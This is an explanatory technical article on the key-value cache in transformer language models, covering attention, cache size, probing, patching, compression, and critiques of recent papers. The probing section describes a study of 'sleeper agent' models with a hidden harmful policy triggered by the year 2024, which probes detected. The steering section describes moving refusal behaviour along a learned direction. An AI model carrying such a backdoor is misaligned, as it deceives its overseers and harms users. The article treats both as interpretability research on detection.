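# The key-value cache as stored state in transformer language models

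## What is the key-value cache and how does attention use it?

The key-value cache, or KV cache, is the record that a transformer language model keeps of the text it has processed so far. For each piece of text, every attention layer saves two kinds of vector, called keys and values. When the model processes later pieces, it can access earlier ones only through these vectors. The cache saves computing time because the model does not have to process the whole text again for each new word. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, are interested in the cache because it holds what a model carries forward from earlier text. They have trained classifiers to read it, swapped parts of it between texts, edited it, and trained caches that were not computed from any text.

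### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models do this with a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3-8B). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

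Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The full equations also rescale the vector before each part, a step that most analyses leave out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Each token position has its own residual stream, and only attention moves information between streams.

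### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at a position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, often 128 numbers long. The query represents what the current token looks for, the key what a token can be found by, and the value what it passes on when found. To compute its output at position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the keys at all positions up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

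$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The exponentials and the division, together known as the softmax, make the weights positive and make them sum to one. The square root keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Without the square root, a typical score at *d* = 128 would be around 11 in size, and the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position. They suspected that training signals become extremely small when this happens.

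For example, suppose a head reads two entries, where an entry is the keys and values saved for one token position. After the division by √*d*, the query's score is ln 3 against the first key and 0 against the second. The exponentials of these scores are 3 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 4, gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first value is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), the output is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25).

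Keys and values have separate roles in this sum. Replacing the first value with (5, 0) changes the output to (3.75, 0.25) but leaves the weights unchanged. Replacing the first key so that its score falls to 0 changes both weights to 0.5 but leaves the values unchanged. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Experiments on cached keys and cached values can therefore give quite different results, even at the same token.

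Entries also compete for weight. Add a third entry to the example, with score ln 4 and value (0, 0). The exponentials are now 3, 1 and 4, the weights 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the output shrinks to (0.375, 0.125). The first two entries are the same as before, but each now contributes half as much. (Attention sinks, entries that draw much attention while passing on little content, have roughly this effect.)

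Finally, the head multiplies its output by a fourth learned matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream, and the layer sums the results from all its heads.

Nothing described so far gives the head information about the order of the tokens. Most modern models add this information with rotary encoding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that rotary encoding acts on queries and keys inside the attention mechanism, not on the residual stream. It rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position but leaves the value unchanged, so moving a cached entry to a new position requires re-rotating only its key.

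### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a prompt in two phases. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka illustrates them with the prompt "Time flies". In the first phase, prefill, the model processes both prompt tokens in a single pass, and every attention layer saves their keys and values. The output at the last position gives probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model's sampling rule picks "fast".

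In the second phase, decoding, the model takes only the new token, "fast", as input. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for "fast", compares the query with the new key and the saved keys for "Time" and "flies", and appends the new key and value to the cache. The model then predicts the token after "fast" and repeats the process with that token. Without a cache, the model would have to process all three tokens of "Time flies fast" to predict the fourth, then all four to predict the fifth, and so on.

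The model does not need to save queries. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the formula for the newest position *t* uses the keys and values of all positions up to *t*, but only the query at *t*. After each step, the model can discard the residual streams, queries and attention weights of earlier tokens. Only the cache and the newly chosen token pass from one decoding step to the next. The new token gets its cache entry when the model processes it in the following step.

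During prefill, the model handles many tokens at once, which keeps the processor busy with arithmetic. During decoding, it does little arithmetic per step but has to fetch the entire cache from memory each time. Singh (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever" in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

### Why an entry never changes

During prefill the model has the whole prompt available, so without a restriction an early token could attend to later ones. Causal masking prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight. During decoding the later tokens do not exist yet, so in both phases each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

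Each cache entry depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, which we can check layer by layer. The embedding at position *i* depends only on token *i*. Suppose that at some layer the residual stream at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The same is then true of that layer's keys and values, because the model computes each from the vector at a single position. Attention at position *i* combines values only from positions 1 to *i*, and the MLP uses only the vector at position *i*, so the residual stream entering the next layer at *i* also depends only on tokens 1 to *i*. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Adding a token at the end of the text therefore cannot change any earlier entry.

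This is a drawback when a later word clarifies an earlier one. In "The bank was steep", the model writes the entry for "bank" before "steep" can influence it, and cannot correct that entry afterward. Any information from "steep" about which kind of bank is meant has to go into the entries for "steep" or later tokens.

Two prompts that begin with the same tokens produce the same entries until they diverge, so a server can compute the entries for a shared opening once and use them for both. According to Sebastian Raschka, this requires the same model, tokenization, positions and prefix tokens. If a passage follows different openings in two prompts, its entries can't be reused, because from the second layer up they depend on the tokens before it. Reuse saves enough computation that *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes treating caches as files that a publisher could produce once and other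 parties could load. The interpretability library TransformerLens also lets researchers freeze a cache, in its *key_value_cache* module, and run many different continuations on one unchanged prefix.

"The same entries" is exact mathematically and nearly exact in practice. In *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) formally define this property as prefix invariance: if two inputs agree up to position *t*, their attention outputs up to *t* must also agree. They then show that the number format MXFP8 violates it. MXFP8 saves memory by storing numbers in eight bits with a shared scale for each group of 32, and for the values, each group covers 32 consecutive tokens. In their example, a very small value at token 32 stays nonzero after rounding when the value at token 55 is 0. When the value at token 55 is 1, the shared scale grows and the small value rounds to zero.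 A query at position 47 then uses that zero, even though the mask hides token 55 from it.

Patel and colleagues measured the effect of this leak by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base's predictions on full texts of 32,000 tokens with its predictions on the prefixes alone. The most likely next token differed 0.416% of the time with the standard eight-bit method, 0.021% with a corrected method, and 0.015% in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Some difference remains even in a correct implementation, because a computer adds the same numbers in a different order when the text has a different length, and the order affects rounding. The leak is therefore small and specific to one storage scheme, so for most experiments on the cache it is safe to treat an entry as fixed once the model writes it.

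### How large a cache is

The size of a cache follows from a count of the numbers in it. Each token adds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer, so

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128, so one entry is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, takes roughly 17 GB, slightly more than the model's eight billion weights at the same precision. The larger Llama-3-70B needs 42 GB at that length, according to Singh.

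These figures would be even higher without attention designs that reduce how much the model stores. In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which the Llama-3 models use, each group of query heads shares one set. In multi-head latent attention, the model saves a single compressed vector per token and layer, from which it can rebuild the keys and values.

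### Probing, patching and steering

Most of the evidence about what a cache contains and what its contents do comes from three kinds of experiment. Researchers developed all three mainly on the residual stream, but the methods need little change to work on the cache because keys and values are computed from the residual stream by a matrix multiplication.

**Probing** tests whether a property can be read off a model's internal vectors. A researcher collects vectors from many inputs, labels each input, and fits a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follow a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. They took prompts in which the assistant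 answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average residual-stream vector of the "no" prompts from that of the "yes" prompts. They then scored each new input by taking the dot product of its vector with this difference. The scores separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

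A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

**Patching** tests how an internal vector affects a model's output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a vector from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, which used the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng's team added random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", which made the probability of "Seattle" drop sharply. They then restored one vector at a time from the undisturbed run, at one layer and one position, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. The recovery stood out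 at two sites, the feed-forward blocks of early layers at the subject's tokens and the attention blocks of late layers at the final token. At the second site, attention fetches information from earlier positions, which it can do only through their keys and values. In a cache experiment, the researcher swaps those keys and values directly.

**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal vector *h* as it runs. The added vector is usually found by subtracting the average internal vector over one set of prompts from the average over a contrasting set. The difference *v* is multiplied by a chosen strength α, so *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. In the best-known case, which Barez and colleagues describe, Arditi and colleagues (2024) contrasted prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers. Moving the residual stream along the resulting direction made refusals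 more or less likely. This is evidence that the direction influences refusal. It is weaker evidence about how refusal works, because an added vector can disturb several things at once and a direction that works in one model or task may fail in another.

Changing the residual stream at one position also changes the rest of that token's processing, including the keys and values that higher layers compute for it. If a researcher instead changes a saved key or value after prefill, the change can affect only later tokens that attend to that position, because the token itself has already gone through the model.

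## Does the cache hold anything that the text does not?

Researchers describe the cache in two ways. Some say it only saves work, because the model could discard it and compute the same keys and values again from the tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a computational shortcut, not an information store". Others describe it as the model's state, because earlier tokens affect later ones only through it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) takes this view from control theory, where a system's state is whatever one must know about its past to predict its future. Both descriptions are correct as long as the cache matches what the model would compute from its current text. They conflict when someone deletes part of the text but keeps the cache entries for later tokens, or changes entries directly.

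### When the cache matches the text

Let *s* be a text of *n* tokens, *X*ₙ all the keys and values that the model has saved for it, and *w* the next token. Pakniyat proves that there are two functions, φ and η, such that

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z(s \circ w) = \eta(X_n, w) = z_{\text{full}}(s \circ w)$$

Here *s* ∘ *w* is the text with *w* added, and *z* is the list of scores that the model turns into probabilities for the token after *w*. The old cache and the new token therefore determine both the new cache and the scores. These scores equal *z*_full, the scores from running the model over the whole text without a cache.

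The proof goes layer by layer. At each layer, the model uses only *w*'s own residual stream and the saved keys and values of the earlier tokens. Adding a token does not change earlier entries, so the saved vectors are the same ones a full run would produce, and the prediction is therefore the same.

The saved-work view depends on the equality with *z*_full, because a server can then delete the cache and rebuild it from the text without loss. The state view requires only φ and η, which take the new token as their only text input.

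On real hardware, cached and recomputed values are equal up to rounding. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two methods produced different token sequences every time, even when the model always chose the most likely token. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed. The differences thus came from the order in which the computer added numbers, not from extra content in the cache.

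The same reasoning limits how much information a new entry can add. Anyone who has the earlier entries and the new token can compute the new entry, so the entry adds no more information than the token does. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a theorem that, given all earlier entries, the entropy of the new one is at most the model's surprisal at the new token. If surprisal averages 3 bits per token, each new entry adds at most 3 bits on average, although it takes up 128 KiB in Llama-3-8B.

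The text determines the cache, so the cache as a whole cannot hold more information than the text. *KV-PRM* (2026) argues that the cache is denser in information than text, by a factor of at least the order of *d*/log|*V*|, where *d* is the width of the vectors and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The argument assumes that models represent features as directions in their vector space. Its claim is about density per position, so it does not contradict the limit on the whole cache. One cache entry can hold information about many earlier tokens, whereas a word in the text is only that word. This density starts to matter when a system keeps only some positions.

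Entropy also does not measure how much computation it takes to reach a result. A cache entry may hold a conclusion that the text implies but does not state. The conclusion adds no information in the technical sense, but without it the model would have to make the inference again when processing a later token.

### KV-Direct and the 5 KB claim

Qasim and colleagues propose to replace the cache with something much smaller. Their scheme, KV-Direct, saves one residual-stream vector per token and recomputes keys and values from it on demand. For layer ℓ and position *p*, the formulas are

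$$K_p^{(\ell)} = R_p\,\mathrm{norm}(h_p^{(\ell)})\,W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad V_p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{norm}(h_p^{(\ell)})\,W_V^{(\ell)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream entering the layer, "norm" rescales it, the matrices *W* are the model's fixed weights and *R*ₚ is the rotation for position *p*.

They tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In every layer with full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit. With and without a cache, all six models also produced the same 30 tokens in answer to one prompt. (Chodavarapu and Xu's outputs ran to as many as 128 tokens, which gave rounding more chances to tip a close choice.)

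Qasim and colleagues ran a patching experiment meant to show that the residual stream is the model's complete state. They ran a model on "What language is spoken in France?", replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?", and let the run continue. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose, and its output probabilities were identical to those of the Australia run.

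This had to happen because once every position at a layer holds the Australia vectors, the higher layers receive nothing from the France prompt and finish the Australia run. The result also covers only one prediction, because the next token starts from its own embedding and must pass through the lower layers, where it needs keys and values that the patched layer's vectors do not supply.

The same problem affects the memory claim. On Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes 2 × 34 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 136 KB per token. One residual vector has 2,560 numbers and takes 5 KB, which is 27 times less. Qasim and colleagues write that this single vector serves all the layers. But the formula for layer ℓ requires the vector that enters layer ℓ, and a token has a different one at each of the 34 layers. What the scheme saves therefore depends on which vector it keeps:

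| Saved for each token (Gemma 3-4B) | Bytes | Work to recover the keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values of every layer | 139,264 | None |
| Residual vector of every layer | 174,080 | Two matrix multiplications per layer |
| Residual vector entering the first layer | 5,120 | A full run of the model over the text |
| The token's number in the vocabulary | 4 | A full run of the model over the text |

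Saving every layer's vector means recovery takes little computation, but in five of the six models it uses more memory than the cache. The exception is Qwen3-0.6B, whose residual vector (1,024 numbers) is narrower than one layer's keys and values together (2,048). Saving only the vector that enters the first layer takes 5 KB, but that vector is the token's embedding, which the model can already look up from the token's number. Saving only a middle layer's vector would not help either, because the model can compute the later layers from it but cannot in general recover the earlier ones.

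Qasim and colleagues combine the memory figure for one option with the compute figure for another. Their estimate of the compute that recomputing takes, and their timings in which it is up to five times faster than reading the cache, cover only the matrix multiplications and assume that the needed layer's vector is already available. But their prototype runs the whole model over the whole text. On five models it matched the scores obtained with a cache, as ordinary inference without a cache should. On Gemma 3-4B, the model behind the 5 KB figure, accuracy on the HellaSwag sentence-completion test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing among four endings. The prototype did not reproduce the window that limits each token's attention to recent tokens in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers.

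The paper is right that the text determines the cache, as Pakniyat's proposition also implies. It does not show that storing 5 KB per token can replace the cache with little extra computation.

### When text and cache come apart

Suppose a text consists of passage A followed by passage B. The *conditioned cache* for B is the set of entries the model computes for B when A comes before it. The *plain cache* for B is the set it computes from B alone. The two caches cover the same tokens, but their entries can differ from the second layer up.

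If a server deletes A's entries but keeps the conditioned entries for B, the remaining cache still depends on the deleted words. Recomputing it from the remaining text would give a different state, the plain cache. Pakniyat's φ and η still determine what the model does next, because they work on any cache, but the result no longer equals that of a full run over the text. The equality also fails when researchers alter entries directly, as in concept injection, where they add a vector that represents a concept and ask the model whether it notices. Such a cache may not be one that any text could produce.

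Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, tested whether conditioned entries carry usable information about deleted text. In their example, a model reads "register S is online" and later "M mirrors S". They dropped the first statement's entries and asked for the state of M, then repeated the test with "offline" in place of "online". The remaining tokens and positions were identical, so a plain cache would have given the same answer both times. Of the answers that changed, 99 followed the deleted word and 0 went against it on Qwen3-8B, compared with 90 and 1 on Ministral-3-8B and 80 and 0 on Gemma-4-12B.

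These counts leave out pairs in which the answer did not change. In a replication on Qwen3-8B, the answer changed in 131 of 256 pairs, about half. The wording of the later statement also affected the results. When it said that a flag "was made consistent with" a check result, Qwen3-8B recovered the deleted result 94% of the time. When it said "was written from" instead, the rate was 52%, about what guessing would give.

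A fixed-size cache produces the same situation without any special wording. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested five models that kept only the latest 512 cache entries. Each model read a secret code followed by filler, then chose the code from four options. Once the code was no longer in the last 512 tokens, recomputing those tokens from scratch gave an average accuracy of 24.4%, about the level of guessing. Keeping their original entries instead gave 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B. The remaining entries therefore do not always hold usable information about the dropped text, at least in the smaller models.

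Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, compared the two kinds of cache in models they trained to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. Once a summary is written, the system deletes the block's entries but keeps the summary's. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their version of Qwen3-8B scored 66.1%. The score fell to 50.8% when they recomputed each summary's entries without its block, leaving the words unchanged.

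Part of this drop may come from training, since the model had learned to work with conditioned entries and the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. But a second experiment shows that the summaries' entries hold information that their words do not. Kontonis and colleagues planted a random five-digit passcode in a block, and a probe on the entries of the unrelated summary text recovered 60–70% of the digits, compared with 10% by chance. *AbridgeKV* (2026) replaces the summary with learned pause tokens, which have no words that could state a fact. Models recalled a value from a deleted block in 73% of cases, compared with 98% with the full cache and never when the pause tokens' entries were also removed.

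What conditioned entries retain can also be unwelcome. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models histories in which a later record replaces an earlier one. In one, Mike Mignola of Dark Horse Comics created the character Abe Sapien, until an invented update names Andrew Stanton of Pixar instead. "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" then has a historical answer and a current one. The researchers hid the old record and treated the later entries in three ways. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was:

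| Later entries | Historical questions | Current questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as they were | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Kept, but moved to close the gap | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Recomputed in place without the old record | 44.8% | 95.7% |

Moving the entries had little effect, so the historical knowledge was lost because the entries' content changed, not because their position did. The same content also interfered with questions about the present.

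Content left over from earlier text is a privacy problem when several users share a cache. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports that answers generated from a passage's reused entries could include a family name that had appeared only before the passage. The system now computes reusable entries from the document alone, as a plain cache.

### Log-augmented generation

Other systems keep conditioned entries on purpose. *Log-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to let a model draw on its reasoning about earlier questions. The system answers a question in several rounds, and in each round the model either answers or asks for more information. Afterward, the system runs the model over all of its responses but stores only the entries for the last one. When a new question arrives, the system finds the three most similar stored logs, re-rotates their keys for their new positions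 and places the entries before the prompt.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents (Musique and 2WikiMultiHop) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA and MMLU-Pro). Chen and colleagues built the logs from 70% of each set and tested on the rest. They compared conditioned entries with plain entries for the same last response, and with logs supplied as text. The percentages of correct answers on the unseen questions were:

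| | No logs | Text, last response | Text, all responses | Plain entries | Conditioned entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | 27.0 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 51.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 48.3 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | 18.5 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.3 |

Conditioned entries did better than plain ones on all four sets, although both methods store the same tokens. The natural explanation is that conditioned entries retain reasoning, but this may not be the only one. A passage encoded alone has its own first token, which can become an attention sink and interfere with the model when several such passages are placed side by side.

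The advantage over text is less consistent. On 2WikiMultiHop, the full text of the earlier reasoning did better than conditioned entries, and on MMLU-Pro, conditioned entries beat the last response as text by about one question in 300. The large gain on GPQA comes from roughly 135 questions. The model answered 41 of them correctly with conditioned entries and 26 with plain ones. Conditioned entries also reduced the average number of rounds on Musique from 3.90 without logs to 2.68.

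Chen and colleagues then varied how many entries they stored. Keeping only the entries for the model's final action (its answer or its next query) cut storage by a factor of 6.3 on average and still beat using no logs on all four datasets. Keeping the last three responses raised accuracy slightly on Musique and 2WikiMultiHop but lowered it to 20.7% on GPQA and to 34.3% on MMLU-Pro, where the model reached 41.3% with no logs.

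## What can probes read out of cached keys and values?

Kontonis and colleagues recovered the passcode digits from an unrelated summary by applying a probe to the cache itself. The input to such a probe is the key or value at a chosen layer, head and token position. If the label describes a whole passage, many vectors must first be combined into one, usually by averaging over positions, heads or layers, which loses much of the detail.

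### Why a key holds less than the residual stream

A head computes its key by multiplying the rescaled residual stream *h* by a matrix. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the key's numbers, with weights *w*, so

$$k \cdot w = (h\,W_K) \cdot w = h \cdot (W_K w)$$

A linear probe on a key is also a linear probe on the residual stream, but it can use only the directions that the head's key matrix passes on. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a key has 128. Suppose the residual stream records a noun's gender and number in two separate directions, and one head's key matrix keeps only the direction for number. A probe on that key can recover number but not gender, while another head's value may contain both. A failed probe on one head is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the cache.

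Rotary encoding also complicates probing keys, because the same content gives different numbers at different positions. A researcher can undo the rotation before training the probe, or probe the values, which are not rotated.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, measured what the projection loses. They trained a small model (114 million parameters) with multi-head latent attention, in which the cache holds a short separate key for position beside each compressed vector. They then fitted the same linear probes to the compressed vector (128 numbers) and to the residual stream (512 numbers). At layer 12 of 24, the accuracies were:

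| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The compressed vector retains some information about position, since 21.7% accuracy is more than three times the 6.25% that guessing would give. S and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vector discards position because the separate key already supplies it. The results come from one model, fine-tuned on simple stories.

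The keys and values of different heads in a layer also overlap. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a linear combination of a few heads' keys or values can approximate those of another head. According to *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025), keys from different heads largely occupy the same subspace once a rotation aligns them. Two heads may therefore hold similar content in different coordinates. If so, a probe trained on one would fail on the other unless the two were aligned first.

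Some studies read keys alone. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) projected a vision-language model's cached keys for image patches onto the direction of greatest variation, then correlated the resulting scores with the patches' order in the sequence. The correlation was 1.62 times as strong when the model hallucinated as when its answer was faithful to the image. This links the keys' content to hallucinations but does not show that it causes them.

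### "Beyond Speedup" and judging answers from the cache

In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using the cache as a representation of text, because servers already store it and would need extra memory to keep hidden states. They first averaged the keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B over tokens, heads and layers to classify texts. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia topics, accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 94.8% for a dedicated embedding model from Google and 7.2% for random vectors. On a set of Amazon reviews, however, the cache reached only 35.3%, compared with 52.2% for random vectors.

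The averaged cache therefore contains some information about topic, but it is unclear whether it contains less than the hidden states do. Xing and colleagues' hidden-state results match their cache results to four decimal places on all four datasets. Two different sets of vectors would be very unlikely to match this closely, so an error in the evaluation or the reporting is more plausible.

Their self-evaluation method estimates whether an answer is correct without training a probe. It joins the value vectors of all heads and averages them over layers, which gives one vector *e*ₜ per token. It then measures the distance and the angle between each token's vector and the next:

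$$\Delta r_t = \lVert e_{t+1} - e_t \rVert, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = \arccos\frac{e_{t+1} \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

One score averages a weighted sum of the two quantities. Another treats each pair as a complex number and takes the magnitude of the average. The idea comes from Chain-of-Embedding, a 2025 method that follows hidden states from layer to layer. The table gives the AUROC in percent on two sets of mathematical problems, where 50 is the level of guessing:

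| | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, TheoremQA | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Qwen2-7B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, weighted sum | 64.4 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 88.9 |
| Cache, complex number | 64.1 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| Hidden states, better of two scores | 73.1 | 63.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Highest token probability | 59.2 | 45.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 |

The cache does better than hidden states in three of the four columns, but the hidden-state figures come from the earlier paper, and those for Llama are from an older version of the model. The token-probability figures for Qwen2 are oddly low. Its AUROC of 4.9 on TheoremQA means that token probability almost always ranks wrong answers above right ones. Reversing the sign of the score would give 95.1 on TheoremQA and 87.6 on MATH, higher than either cache score.

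Xing and colleagues trained a probe to switch models between fast and slow reasoning. They had each model answer training problems both directly and with long reasoning, then labeled each problem's difficulty as 0 if the direct answer was correct and short, 25 if it was correct but long, 75 if only long reasoning succeeded, and 100 if both failed. The probe, a small neural network, learned to predict this label from pooled keys and values. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a marker that starts long reasoning. One version runs this check once, before the answer begins. Another repeats it during the answer and can start or stop long reasoning midway.

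The best-known result is that rechecking cut Qwen3-8B's output on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 4,150 tokens to 727, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. But most of that saving is also available without a probe, by always answering directly. A more informative comparison is with choosing at random which problems get long reasoning. For a given average number of tokens, the expected accuracy of random choice lies on a straight line between the two modes:

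| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B (tokens) | Random choice, same tokens | DeepSeek-R1-14B (tokens) | Random choice, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 56.8% (616) | – | 53.6% (540) | – |
| Always long reasoning | 61.0% (4,150) | – | 59.0% (1,839) | – |
| Decide once | 60.4% (3,963) | 60.8% | 57.8% (1,506) | 57.6% |
| Recheck | 57.8% (727) | 56.9% | 56.6% (657) | 54.1% |

The largest advantage over random choice is 2.5 points, or about 12 problems, and the reported settings are the best of three tried on these same problems. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, rechecking made Qwen3-8B slightly less accurate than always answering directly (89.2% against 90.4%) and used more tokens. These results are weak evidence that the pooled cache separates hard problems from easy ones.

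In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) insert a special token into a partly written solution instead of averaging. The token attends to the whole cache at every layer, using small additional weights that are active only for that token. A small network turns the token's final vector into an estimate that the solution is correct. The training targets change linearly from 0.5 to 1 if the solution ends correctly, or to 0 if it does not. Zhuang and colleagues argue that a last-layer hidden state is a lossy summary of the text, whereas the cache keeps every token and layer separate. They report better results than earlier verifiers on mathematics, and up to 90% fewer tokens when the system stops unpromising solutions early. However, the reader here is the entire model plus trained weights, so it may compute that a solution is wrong while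 reading the cache, even if no entry records this.

### How many bits and dimensions keys and values need

Compression is another way to measure what the cache contains. If researchers store the cache less precisely and the model's outputs stay the same, those outputs did not depend on the lost detail. This method requires no labels, but it does not identify what the remaining content is.

The two main methods of compressing the cache are quantization, which rounds each number to one of a few levels, and rank reduction, which keeps only some directions of each vector. By 2024, KIVI could store keys and values at 2 bits per number, and KVQuant at 3 bits with little loss, according to Singh. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by giving each direction its own number of bits, which can be zero. It compresses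 the caches of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by a factor of 5.82, from 16 bits per number to about 2.75, with the first 4 and latest 128 tokens left at full precision. In all 18 comparisons, the score stayed within two standard errors of the original. *AnchorKV* (2026) compresses the cache by a factor of 20, to less than one bit per number, and scores close to the full cache on long-text benchmarks.

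Many studies have found that keys need more precision than values. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, Gupta and Li (2026) added random noise to the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 3% of the typical size of the numbers in each layer. The model's most likely next token stayed the same 99.2% of the time with noise in the values, but only 61.7% of the time with noise in the keys. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) replaced scattered numbers with noise. At one level of damage, accuracy fell from 18.0% to 17.5% when the noise was in the values and to 1.8% when it was in the keys.

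Laus and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain the difference. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the expected squared error in a head's output is

$$D \approx \sum_{i,c} a_i^2\,\lVert v_i W_O - o\rVert^2\, q_c^2\; \mathbb{E}[\delta k_{ic}^2] \;+\; \sum_{i,c} a_i^2\,\lVert W_{O,c}\rVert^2\; \mathbb{E}[\delta v_{ic}^2]$$

Here δ*k* and δ*v* are the errors in component *c* of entry *i*'s key and value, *a* is the attention weight, *o* is the output and *W*_O is the head's output matrix. An error in a value passes straight into the weighted sum. An error in a key matters only if the query is large in that component and the entry's value differs from the output. If the value equals the output, moving attention to or from the entry changes nothing. When the query component is large, even a small key error can have a large effect.

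The number of bits keys need depends on how they are rounded as well as how sensitive they are to noise. Keys have a few components that are very large at almost every token. Suppose one component of a key is 70 and the rest are around 2. With 4 bits and one scale for the whole vector, the levels are 10 apart, so the rest all round to 0. KIVI instead gives each component its own scale across many tokens, which preserves the differences in the small components.

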